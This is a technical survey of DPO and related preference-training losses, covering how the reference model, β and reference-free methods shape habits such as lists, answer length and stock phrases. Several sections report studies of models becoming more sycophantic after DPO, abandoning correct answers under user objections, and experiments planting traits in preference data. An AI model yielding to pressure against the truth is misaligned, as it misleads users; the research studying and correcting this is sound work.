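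One explanation the paper doesn't test is that DPO made the model more obedient in general. Some of the objections are also instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so a model that follows instructions more readily will change its answer more often. In a side experiment that fits this idea, telling the SFT model in its system prompt that it yields to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points, while telling it that it was extremely sycophantic raised it by less than one point. So changing an answer under pressure seems to be a different habit from flattery. The drop in refusals that Bhalla and colleagues observed after DPO on Dolci would also fit greater obedience.

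The difference between these habits may explain why Bhalla and colleagues saw so little change on general sycophancy tests, though their SFT model had also scored high already. Blank and colleagues saw something similar when the user objected and named a wrong option. The Olmo 3 model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left little room for an increase, and 96.7% of the time after.

A judge's taste can also reach a model without obvious examples in the data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines which brands models recommend. GPT-4o was the only judge for the Tülu 3 preference data. Where its favourite brand differed from that of Tülu's base model, DPO moved the model's choice towards GPT-4o's favourite by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). A search of 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs for explicit examples found the brand in question in three chosen responses and one rejected response.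 The search doesn't rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

### Other losses and other data

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophantic agreement that DPO did. Most of the effect therefore depends on the contrast with the rejected responses. Blank and colleagues obtained similar or larger increases with six other preference methods:

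- KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, gave 33.6%.
- Two versions of APO gave 32.4% and 44.5%.
- IPO gave 42.4%, SimPO 39.2% and ORPO 44.1%.

The highest APO figure is unreliable because about half of that model's second answers contained no readable letter. The SimPO and ORPO results are more reliable, and they matter more here because neither loss contains a reference model. This habit can therefore grow without a reference term.

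DPO doesn't always increase sycophantic agreement. In the official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. GPT-4o had selected the preference pairs for that DPO run from the answers of many models. When Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on delta learning pairs for the Tülu prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%, and with the Olmo 3 data it rose to 28.6%. They suggest drawing responses from many models, which makes a large gap in sycophancy between the chosen and rejected responses less likely.

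This evidence covers only Olmo and Tülu models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of test, multiple-choice questions followed by an objection. The DPO runs used the length-normalised loss with β = 5, so the effect could be larger or smaller with the standard loss.

### Filtering the data

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophantic agreement by deleting the preference pairs thought to be responsible. To find these pairs, they measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then looked for pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Deleting up to 60,000 pairs didn't lower the rate of sycophantic agreement, although earlier researchers had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after deleting 30,000 pairs found with the same method.

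Training on random subsets of the delta learning pairs helps explain the failure. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. The effect grows gradually with the number of pairs, and almost any large subset is enough to produce it. A filter that leaves 200,000 pairs can therefore work only if the pairs it removes contain most of the signal.

The researchers also tried the reverse, searching for the most sycophantic pairs. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt about yielding to pressure raised the SFT model's probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs gave a sycophancy rate less than 3 points higher than training on a random 25,000. They used the prompt only to select the data and gave it to neither the policy nor the reference model during DPO.

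Format is easier to filter than agreement because a script can detect it, but filtering can discard much of the data. *From Lists to Emojis* deleted every pair that contained bold type or lists, which removed 57% of the data, and the reward model trained on the rest was less accurate. A loss that separated format from quality reduced the bias with much less harm to accuracy.

### Correcting the training signal

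Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to stop a model from learning a habit found in the preference data. Each is meant to account for the habit by other means, so that training pushes the policy less towards it.

| Correction | How it works |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes tokens or whole examples that show the habit |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the habit from the reward in the loss |
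| Activation steering | Adds a direction that represents the habit to the model's internal activity during training |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction during training that asks for the habit |

Filtering and reward shaping change neither model directly. In the paper's general description, steering changes the policy's activations, while inoculation prompting changes its input. The formal version instead measures how much the steering or prompt raises a response's probability under the frozen reference model, then adds that amount to the DPO margin. The paper notes that developers can alter either model. The choice matters because shifting both models' log-probabilities equally would leave the implicit reward unchanged.

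The researchers first tested the corrections on the planted traits described earlier, which also included formality, avoidance of conflict and a tendency to mention goblins. In the planted preference pairs, only the chosen response showed the trait. With 5% of prompts altered at each stage, the model mentioned goblins in half its answers to a set of benchmark questions.

Prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits considerably. Removing individual tokens worked less well, except for the goblin trait, which depends on a few specific words. The SFT model already had the trait and served as both starting point and reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the final rate came from each stage.

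The ranking was different for ordinary formatting, where token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring the SFT model's rates, usually with little loss of benchmark accuracy. Results depended heavily on how the researchers detected each format. Sparse-autoencoder features affected the other formats less than simpler detectors did, but removed less of the formatting overall.

On refusals, reward shaping was the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses made the model less responsive to that direction later. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, which contained the refusals that the data discouraged.

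None of the methods worked reliably on most of the narrow habits, such as praising users who ask about physics. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. When a habit appears in few pairs or overlaps with other habits, the preference data provide little signal for correcting it.

### Separating the data from the reference model

These experiments indicate that much of the change during DPO comes from the preference data. Reversing the labels on the same pairs reduced sycophantic agreement from 38.1% to 0.6%, and losses without a reference model also increased sycophantic agreement. The good predictions for formatting also support this. But those predictions concern the change from the SFT model to the DPO model, and a model can inherit its whole starting rate even if the data explain every later change.

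Blank and colleagues trained two SFT models on the full Olmo 3 preference data. The Olmo 3 model went from 12.5% to 31.6%, and the Tülu 3 model from 11.4% to 28.6%, which are increases of 1.17 and 1.14 nats in log-odds. The odds rule predicts such similar increases if the data determine the shift and the SFT model determines where it starts. However, the two starting rates are too similar for a real test. SFT models that begin with very different rates and train on the same pairs would provide better evidence.

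None of these experiments varied the reference model independently of the starting weights, so they can't separate the influence of the two.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to suppress questionable fan fiction. They deleted the relevant examples from the preference data, yet DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found many more examples in the SFT data. In their explanation, the model had learned the behaviour during SFT, and DPO on other, related examples strengthened it.

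## Which model to use as the reference

Developers nearly always use the SFT model as the reference, but the DPO loss can use any model that can assign a probability to the responses in the dataset. By the odds rule, the best policy's log-odds for a habit are the reference model's log-odds plus Δr/β, whichever model the policy started from. So if raters are indifferent to a habit, training moves the policy's rate towards the reference model's rate, provided that some pairs differ in the habit.

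| Reference model | Rate towards which training pulls such a habit |
|---|---|
| The SFT model | The SFT model's own rate |
| A model fine-tuned on the chosen responses | The rate of whoever wrote those responses |
| An outside model | The outside model's rate |
| A copy of the policy, renewed during training | The policy's own recent rate |

Most comparisons of these options report win rates or benchmark scores. Length is the only stylistic habit that any of them measures.

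### A substitute for the SFT model

In the original procedure, the reference is the SFT model, which also writes both responses in every pair. Public datasets often come from a model that the developer doesn't have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, which should bring the reference closer to the model that wrote the responses.

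A substitute reference fine-tuned on the chosen responses has the source model's habits, shifted slightly towards the raters' preferences. Suppose the source uses lists in 80% of its responses and raters prefer plain answers by 60 to 40. Then 64% of pairs have two lists and 32% have exactly one, and the list wins 40% of the mixed pairs. Lists therefore appear in 64% + 12.8% = 76.8% of chosen responses. With this rate in the reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy uses lists 5.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the source itself is the reference. The difference is small, and arises because the raters' preference is counted both in the reference and in the preference training. Fine-tuning the reference on the chosen and rejected responses together would avoid this double counting.

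The change from the developer's own model can be much larger. If that model used lists in 20% of its answers and raters are indifferent to lists, perfect fine-tuning raises the rate to the source's 80%, and the preference data gives DPO no signal to lower it again. Real fine-tuning only partly matches the source. In the bold-section experiment by Geng and colleagues, it moved the average number of bold sections about halfway to the number in the training responses.

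When one teacher wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, a substitute reference fine-tuned on the chosen responses learns only from the chosen teacher. In the earlier example, the chosen teacher uses bold type in 60% of answers and the rejected teacher in 30%. If the reference model uses bold in 40% of answers, the trained model uses it in 70% at β = 1. The substitute starts at 60%, and training on the same preference data raises the rate to 84%.

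### A stronger outside model

Liu and colleagues, whose sweep of β used the Mistral and Tülu 2 SFT models, also trained both with two stronger models as references. These are the best length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the β that produced them:

| Reference model | Mistral-7B | Tülu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 16.25% (β = 0.01) | 10.46% (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25% (β = 1) | 7.85% (β = 1) |
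| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37% (β = 0.01) | 11.17% (β = 1) |

The two outside models score 20.55% and 34.40% on their own, so the stronger one was not the better reference for Mistral. With the Mistral reference, Tülu 2 scored below the 8.50% it had reached before any preference training, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps only if it resembles the model in training. Both Mistral models come from the same pretrained model, and Tülu 2 and Llama 3 both belong to the Llama family. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and four combinations are weak evidence for it. Two of the four differ from the run with the model's own reference by less than a point, which is within the noise of a benchmark with 804 prompts. One of these is the gain for Tülu 2 with Llama 3. Those two models also resemble each other only loosely, since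 Llama 3 has ten times as many parameters and a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). DPO can use a reference with a different tokenizer because it needs only the reference's total log-probability for each response.

Much of the gain from using Mistral Instruct as the reference may also come from imitating it. At β = 10, a pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 0.22 nats, so training does little more than raise the policy's margins to the reference model's. Yet Mistral scored 18.74% at β = 10 with the Mistral Instruct reference, more than in any run with its own reference. The best score, 20.25%, is almost the same as Mistral Instruct's own score.

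This kind of imitation would include style. Suppose that the policy starts with lists in 20% of its answers, the outside model uses them in 80%, and raters have no preference for or against lists. At β = 1, pairs in which the list won start with a gradient weight of 0.94 and pairs in which it lost start with 0.06, so the policy learns to write more lists even though the labels are balanced. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43. A high β, which worked best with the references that helped, therefore also transfers their habits fastest. In real pairs, differences in wording can change the margins by tens of nats and obscure this pattern.

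Liu and colleagues change the reference model and keep the starting weights fixed, as a test of inherited style requires. But they report only win rates for these runs. Win rates don't measure how often the policy writes lists or which phrases it repeats, and the length correction removes part of the difference in length, the easiest habit to measure.

The paper does report length for a more unusual reference, the SFT model without the prompt, which scores a response by how probable the text is on its own. With this reference, Mistral's answers averaged 389 tokens, compared with 359 under ordinary DPO and 205 before training, and its win rate was 13.6%. Under the odds rule, this reference would favour habits common in the model's text as a whole, whether or not they suit the question, but nobody has counted those habits.

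Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, tried outside references on two other models with 7 billion parameters. A reference of the same size that had already been through preference training gave average benchmark scores of 70.1 and 69.7, compared with 68.9 and 68.4 for the models' own SFT versions. A reference with 70 billion parameters gave 67.9 and 68.9. They conclude that previous preference training matters more than size. The benchmarks compare the probabilities of prepared answers and involve no generated text, so they don't measure style.

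Proprietary models such as GPT-4 also can't serve as an outside reference, because they don't provide the log-probabilities that the loss needs. The developer may not know what data an open model was trained on. Kim and colleagues consider this dangerous because a reference already trained on the same preference pairs can have extreme margins on them.

### Updating the reference during training

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps the loss but lets the reference model follow the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, give two update rules:

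- The gradual rule mixes the weights of the two networks: new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.
- The periodic rule replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ training steps.

When the current model replaces the reference, Δ_ref equals Δ_θ again, so every pair returns to a loss of 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO gets stuck when the loss surface flattens during a phase of falling probabilities, and that a fresh reference helps it escape. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes how the KL penalty from a stale reference grows until it dominates the loss. In DPO, however, the gradient weights shrink, and the loss has no separate KL penalty that could dominate it.

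With a Llama 3 model fine-tuned from the pretrained version, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% under DPO to 27.3% with gradual updates and 27.7% with periodic ones. With Meta's instruction-tuned version, it rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with gradual updates and 42.8% with periodic ones. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper and used the settings (α = 0.8 and τ = 32) that had given TR-DPO its best scores on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automatic judge, periodic updates did not improve the instruction-tuned model's score (32.4%, compared with 32.6% for DPO).

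Results with the older Pythia models were also mixed. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the 2.8-billion-parameter model with gradual updates in 42.4% of cases and the DPO model's answers in 32.4%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the model with gradual updates won 35.0% of comparisons and lost 40.6%.

The updates add little computing time, 4.0% for the gradual rule and 2.9% for the periodic one. However, the reference changes during training, so developers have to keep it in memory and can't follow Lambert's suggestion of computing its log-probabilities once in advance. Training also became unstable at α = 0.9 and when τ was below 16.

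It is unclear how often the gradual version updates its reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe an update at every step. The reference would then trail the policy by an average of only nine steps at α = 0.1 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8, so the two settings should behave almost alike, but their win rates were 17.2% and 27.3%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes an update after a fixed number of steps, which would make α matter much more.

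TR-DPO also affected style, at least in length. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared Pythia models at similar KL divergence from the original SFT model and found that TR-DPO generally produced shorter answers than DPO. The exception was a run with α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, which produced long answers because the model repeated words. At equal divergence, both chosen and rejected responses also kept more of their probability under TR-DPO than under DPO, so less probability moved to text outside the data.

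TR-DPO moves further from the SFT model than DPO does at the same β, and it needed a β of 0.03 to match DPO's divergence at β = 0.01. So this comparison does not show that updating the reference shortens answers at a given β.

### Stepwise DPO

Stepwise DPO (sDPO) replaces the reference only a few times. Kim and colleagues divide the preference data into parts and run DPO on each part in turn. The model from each stage becomes the starting point and the reference for the next.

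A version of SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, was trained first on about 12,000 pairs from one dataset and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. Its average benchmark score was 74.31, compared with 72.67 after ordinary DPO on all the data at once. About 70% of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On MT-Bench, where the model writes its own answers, it scored 7.43 instead of 7.35.

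The new reference doesn't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Kim and colleagues ordered the two parts of the data from easy to hard, judging difficulty by how often the SFT model scored the chosen response higher. When they divided the data at random instead, sDPO still replaced the reference between stages but scored 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO.

One explanation of the method treats the reference margin as a lower bound that the policy learns to exceed. After the first stage, the average reference margin on UltraFeedback had risen from −38.6 to −25.1 nats. The margin is only loosely a bound, because the loss rewards a larger margin on every pair but doesn't guarantee that the policy's margin exceeds the reference's on any particular pair.

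### How repeated replacement compounds a preference

Replacing the reference changes what becomes of a habit that raters favour slightly. As with the repeated rounds of DPO in *From Lists to Emojis*, the odds rule adds Δr/β to the habit's log-odds at every stage that runs to its optimum. After k stages, the log-odds are

log-odds after k stages = log-odds in the SFT model + kΔr/β

This is the optimum that a single stage would have at β/k. Take the closing phrase "I hope this helps!", which the SFT model adds to 5% of its answers and which wins 52% of its comparisons. At β = 0.1, its rate develops as follows:

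| Stages completed | Answers with the closing phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 36.7% |
| 5 | 74.2% |
| 10 | 99.4% |

With a fixed reference, the phrase's frequency would level off at 10.5%, however long training lasted. Repeatedly replacing the reference lets it keep rising towards 100%, even though raters are almost evenly split on the phrase.

The habit can keep growing even if no stage of training reaches its optimum. The derivative of the average loss is σ(z) − p, where p is the share of raters who prefer the response with the habit. Replacing the reference resets z to zero, so the derivative becomes ½ − p, and training pushes the habit upwards after every replacement if p is above one half. With a fixed reference, this push fades as the habit approaches the level that matches the raters' preference.

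If raters are indifferent to a habit, it in theory keeps the SFT model's rate through any number of stages, but updates on other pairs can shift that rate by accident. A fixed reference then pulls it back if the data contain pairs that differ in the habit and raters' preferences between them are evenly split. If the reference is replaced at each stage, the shifted rate becomes the new baseline. For example, if each stage happens to add 0.3 nats to the log-odds of using a list, a rate of 80% grows to 98.8% after ten stages.

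The amount of compounding in practice depends on how many times the reference is replaced during training. In the Llama 3 runs, one pass through UltraFeedback took about 480 steps, so the reference could be replaced 14 times with τ = 32. On HH-RLHF, with τ = 512, it could be replaced only twice. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that lowering β under ordinary DPO did not match TR-DPO's quality, so the path of training matters even where the odds rule gives the same optimum.

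### Training again from the SFT model

Pre-DPO changes the reference model but not the starting weights. Pan and colleagues first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then use the result as the reference and train the original SFT model on the same data with DPO. The method needs a full second training run, so they compared it with two passes of ordinary DPO. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned from the pretrained version, the length-controlled win rate was 12.5% under Pre-DPO and 11.0% after two passes of DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 39.3% and 35.2%.

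Other evidence for the method is weaker. Liu and colleagues had already run nearly the same experiment with Mistral, using their best DPO model as the reference. The reference scored 16.24%. The trained model scored 16.75% with the best of five values of β and below the reference with the other four. Yuan and colleagues also found that a preference-trained reference leaves many UltraFeedback pairs pessimistic.

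Pre-DPO deliberately uses a reference already trained on the same pairs, which Kim and colleagues warn against. After SOLAR had trained on UltraFeedback, its average margin on those pairs was 84.4 nats, compared with −38.6 for the SFT model. If training restarted from the SFT model with this reference and β = 0.1, a pair with these average margins would keep a gradient weight above 0.9 until the policy's margin had grown by about 100 nats. Almost all pairs would have nearly the maximum weight, so the weighting would do little to separate useful pairs from harmful ones.

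Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves to test whether it hurts to use a reference already trained on the same pairs. On the first half, such a reference gave a win rate of 13.9%, compared with 12.9% for a reference trained on the other half. On the second half, the figures were 14.1% and 13.8%. Training the reference on the same pairs did not lower the win rate in either case, but these references had made only one pass through their half and may have had less extreme margins than SOLAR.

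The second run usually works best with a higher β. Pan and colleagues found that the best value was between 0.005 and 0.05 for ordinary DPO and between 0.05 and 0.2 for Pre-DPO. Liu and colleagues saw a similar increase with suitable outside references. The odds rule suggests why a higher β can work. If both runs of DPO reached their optimum, they would add Δr/β₁ and Δr/β₂ to a habit's log-odds. For the Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned from its pretrained version, the best values were 0.005 and 0.2, so the first run would add 200Δr and the second only 5Δr. The second run's optimum would then be almost the same as its reference model.

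### Answer length under different references

The Pre-DPO experiments offer the most direct look at how the choice of reference affects a stylistic habit. For each starting model, the data stayed the same while the reference changed, and Pan and colleagues reported the average length of the answers on AlpacaEval 2, apparently in characters:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO, own reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, DPO-trained reference | Pre-DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
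|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned from pretrained | 1,012 | 2,042 | 1,950 | 2,061 | 2,020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 1,956 | 2,026 | 1,797 | 2,095 | 1,846 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned from pretrained | 892 | 1,778 | 1,836 | 1,790 | 1,758 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2,020 | 2,270 | 2,119 | 2,322 | 2,121 |

In all eight Pre-DPO runs, the trained model's answers were within 5% of the length of its reference model's answers. For the two models fine-tuned from pretrained versions, this is weak evidence that the reference influenced length, because ordinary DPO on the same data also roughly doubled the length of their answers.

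The instruction-tuned models are more informative. With Llama, the SimPO-trained reference wrote answers 229 characters shorter than the DPO-trained one, and the policies trained against them differed by 249. With Qwen, the gap was 151 between the references and 201 between the policies. Training Llama against the SimPO-trained reference shortened its answers, although ordinary DPO on the same pairs had lengthened them. The starting weights can't explain these differences, since both policies began from the same ones.

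This suggests that length can come from the reference model itself, but it is not conclusive, because Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate separately for each reference. For both instruction-tuned models, the best β was 0.05 with the DPO-trained reference and 0.1 with the SimPO-trained one, and a higher β tends to shorten answers. Each figure also comes from a single run, and for the Qwen model fine-tuned from its pretrained version, the reference with longer answers produced the policy with shorter ones. Repeating the comparison with equal settings and several runs would take little compute, and researchers could also count lists and stock phrases in the answers.

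### Shifting a habit with a prompt or steering vector

A developer can also change the reference without training another model. An instruction such as "Use lists" makes a model use lists more often, and a steering vector of the kind that Bhalla and colleagues tested can do the same. The developer can apply either one to the policy, the reference model or both during training, then remove it.

Let Δ_θ and Δ_ref be the log-odds of a list under the two models without any such shift, and let Δr be the reward difference in favour of lists. During training, the instruction or vector adds δ_θ to the policy's log-odds and δ_ref to the reference model's. The loss contains only the shifted values, so the odds rule applies to them:

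Δ_θ + δ_θ = Δ_ref + δ_ref + Δr/β

Once the developer removes the shift, the policy is left with

Δ_θ = Δ_ref + Δr/β + δ_ref − δ_θ

Suppose that the reference model uses lists 80% of the time, β is 1 and the shift is 2 nats. The best policy then has these list rates after the shift is gone:

| Shift during training | Raters indifferent | Raters 60:40 for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85.7% |
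| Policy only | 35.1% | 44.8% |
| Reference model only | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Both equally | 80% | 85.7% |

Using an instruction to shift only the policy towards lists during training reduces the habit. The instruction already makes lists more likely, so the weights need less of a tendency towards them to fit the preferences, and only that smaller tendency remains once the instruction is removed. Shifting only the reference model strengthens the habit, because the policy learns to match a baseline with more lists. If both models are shifted equally, the effects cancel.

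Under the same formula, an instruction given only to the reference model can weaken a habit. Telling it to answer in plain prose makes δ_ref negative. If the instruction lowers the reference model's log-odds of a list by 2 nats, the result is the same as raising the policy's log-odds of a list by 2 nats during training.

All of this assumes that the shifts are additive, so the instruction or vector changes the log-odds by a fixed amount whatever else the model has learned. Training can break this assumption. The formula depends on δ_θ at the end of training, and the policy may learn to ignore the instruction instead of losing the habit. If δ_θ falls to zero, the intended reduction does too. Bhalla and colleagues observed a loss of responsiveness after steering on chosen responses, which suggests that this could happen.

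A short run may also produce little of the predicted change. At β = 0.1, a 2-nat shift of the policy towards lists relative to the reference lowers the initial gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.45 for pairs in which the list won and raises it to 0.55 for pairs in which the list lost. With evenly split labels, only this small imbalance pushes the list rate down at first, and it shrinks as the policy approaches the new optimum.

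## Training without a reference model

Several preference methods have no reference model and score a response by its probability under the policy alone. In theory, the loss then no longer pulls the policy towards the SFT model's habits. But the policy still starts from the SFT model's weights, so the habits can survive without a reference term.

### The plain log-probability objective

The simplest reference-free loss is the DPO loss without Δ_ref:

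loss = −log σ(βΔ_θ)

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with β and outside references used the Mistral and Tülu 2 models, prove that this loss corresponds to a reinforcement-learning objective of its own, just as DPO corresponds to the objective of RLHF. The aim is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] + β H(π_θ)

where H(π_θ) = −Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log π_θ(y|x) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible responses. The entropy term takes the place of the KL penalty, and the best policy is

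π*(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the formula behind DPO without the factor π_ref(y|x). It can also be read as DPO with a reference model that gives every response the same probability. If there were N possible responses, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) would equal log N − H(π_θ). Because log N is constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising distance from this reference model, which has no stylistic habits but also no knowledge of language.

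That optimum would be useless as an actual policy, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵¹ sequences of 300 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. At β = 0.1, the best policy would write gibberish unless sensible answers had rewards hundreds of units higher, and preference datasets contain no pairs that would teach this difference. A model trained with the plain loss still writes sentences because it started as a language model. The formula is more useful for calculating the odds between the two responses in a pair, which the loss depends on.

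### What happens to a list habit

If a share p of raters prefer the response with a list, the average plain loss on that pair is lowest at

Δ_θ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

The DPO optimum has the same form plus Δ_ref. For a model that starts with lists in 80% of its answers, the two rules give these rates:

| Raters' split, list : no list | DPO, β = 1 | Plain loss, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | Plain loss, β = 0.1 |
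|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 60:40 | 85.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| 40:60 | 72.7% | 40% | 6.5% | 1.7% |

When labels are evenly split, DPO keeps the reference model's habit, while the plain loss makes both forms equally likely. At β = 1, the plain loss reproduces the raters' split exactly. At β = 0.1, the two methods produce similar results whenever raters have a clear preference, so the reference model matters most for habits to which raters are nearly indifferent.

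In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) expect reference-free scores to favour stock phrases. By Bayes' rule, log π_θ(y|x) includes a term for how common the response is regardless of the prompt, and this term is large for boilerplate such as "That's a great question". A reference model similar to the policy roughly cancels this term.

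The score does have this bias, but the effect on training can go the other way. Pairs in which the stock phrase lost have a high loss and get more gradient weight than pairs in which it won, where the loss is already low. If the phrase wins half the time, training should make it rarer. The bias is more dangerous when a developer uses the score to choose among responses. Liao and colleagues discuss a use close to this, since they want a signal for adjusting the loss on each pair. They didn't count stock phrases in generated answers.

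### CPO, ORPO and SimPO

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds a likelihood term to the plain loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give it as

loss = −log σ(βΔ_θ) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

where λ sets the weight of the new term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen response. Researchers developed CPO for machine translation, and Liu and colleagues describe the likelihood term as a necessary regulariser there.

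Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also has a likelihood term, but works with an average probability per token. Let |y| be the number of tokens in a response and define

p_θ(y|x) = exp( (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) )

The loss is then

loss = −log p_θ(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log [p_θ(y_w|x)/(1 − p_θ(y_w|x))] − log [p_θ(y_l|x)/(1 − p_θ(y_l|x))] )

For example, average token probabilities of 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one correspond to odds of 1 and 1.5, so the quantity inside σ is −0.41.

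In both methods, the likelihood term trains the policy towards the habits of the chosen responses, as it does when added to DPO, so the policy can still inherit the SFT model's habits without a reference model. If the SFT model wrote all the responses and used lists in 80% of them, and raters are indifferent to lists, the likelihood term pulls the policy towards a list rate of 80%, while the preference term pulls it towards even odds between the two responses in pairs where only one has a list.

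SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, has no likelihood term:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and requires the chosen response to lead the rejected one by a target margin γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a scaling factor β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. *RainbowPO* (2024) places SimPO between CPO and ORPO because SimPO drops the reference model as CPO does and normalises for length as ORPO does.

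Liao and colleagues treat γ as the counterpart of the reference model. In the DPO loss, βΔ_ref acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair, while SimPO uses a single margin, γ, for every pair. However, only DPO's margin reflects the reference model's habits. If raters reverse their verdict on a pair, Δ_ref changes sign, because it depends on which response the reference model gives the higher probability. γ stays positive whichever response they prefer, so it carries no information about stylistic habits.

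With evenly split labels, the SimPO loss is lowest when the two responses have the same average log-probability per token, whatever the value of the target margin γ. When raters prefer one response, γ amplifies the preference. If they favour it by 60:40, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.41 without a margin and by about 0.73 with γ = 1. For responses of 300 tokens and β = 2, a score difference of 0.73 corresponds to a difference of 110 nats between the responses' log-probabilities under the policy. By comparison, DPO at β = 0.1 would shift that difference by 4 nats from its value under the reference model.

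| Loss | Replacement for the reference model | Where evenly split labels pull the policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None needed | Odds of the reference model |
| Plain | Entropy term in the equivalent objective | Even odds |
| CPO | Likelihood term | Between even odds and the habits of the chosen responses |
| ORPO | Likelihood term and length normalisation | Between equal average log-probabilities and the habits of the chosen responses |
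| SimPO | Length normalisation and target margin | Equal average log-probabilities |

Because SimPO normalises by length, an opening common to both responses cancels in its loss only if the responses are equally long, whereas in the plain loss it always cancels. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the opening counts twice as much in the chosen response's score as in the rejected one's, so making it more probable lowers the loss slightly. If the lengths are swapped, the loss falls slightly when the opening becomes less probable.

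### Why habits can survive anyway

Training may not bring a model to even odds, even when the loss is lowest there. For the model with an 80% list rate, the plain loss at β = 0.1 starts with a gradient weight of 0.47 on pairs where the list was preferred and 0.53 on pairs where it was rejected. Only this small difference pushes the list rate down.

To see how slow this is, suppose that training uses plain gradient descent and each pair's margin moves independently. While the margin on a consistently labelled pair grows from zero to 10 nats, a list habit on which the labels are evenly split falls only from 80% to about 67%. A much larger β would strengthen the pull towards even odds, but in real pairs, differences in wording and length usually outweigh a list preference of 1.4 nats.

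Habits that both responses share cancel in the plain loss, so the starting weights can preserve them as easily as under DPO.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stay close to the SFT model although the loss doesn't require it. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without losing what they learned earlier. None of these depends on a reference term, and all three should also help stylistic habits persist.

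### Answer length under the plain objective

Liu and colleagues tested the removal of the reference model without adding anything in its place. Using the Mistral model, data and measures of their β sweep, they compared DPO with the plain loss, each at its best β:

| Training | Best β | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |
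| Plain loss | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |

The plain loss improved the model less than DPO did, and answers became more than three and a half times as long as before training. In this case, DPO's reference term limited a change in style.

The likely reason is that Δ_ref corrects for length and Δ_θ alone does not. Longer responses nearly always have lower total probability. At β = 100, the plain loss gives a gradient weight of practically 1 to a pair whose chosen response is 1 nat less probable than the rejected one, and practically 0 to a pair whose chosen response is 1 nat more probable. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore dominate training, while many pairs with a shorter one contribute almost nothing. Under DPO, both kinds of pair start with a weight of 0.5.

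Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen response is longer, a loss based on total log-probability forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which risks degenerate text. Liu and colleagues also found that the plain loss gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but that these probabilities distinguished chosen from rejected responses less clearly than DPO's.

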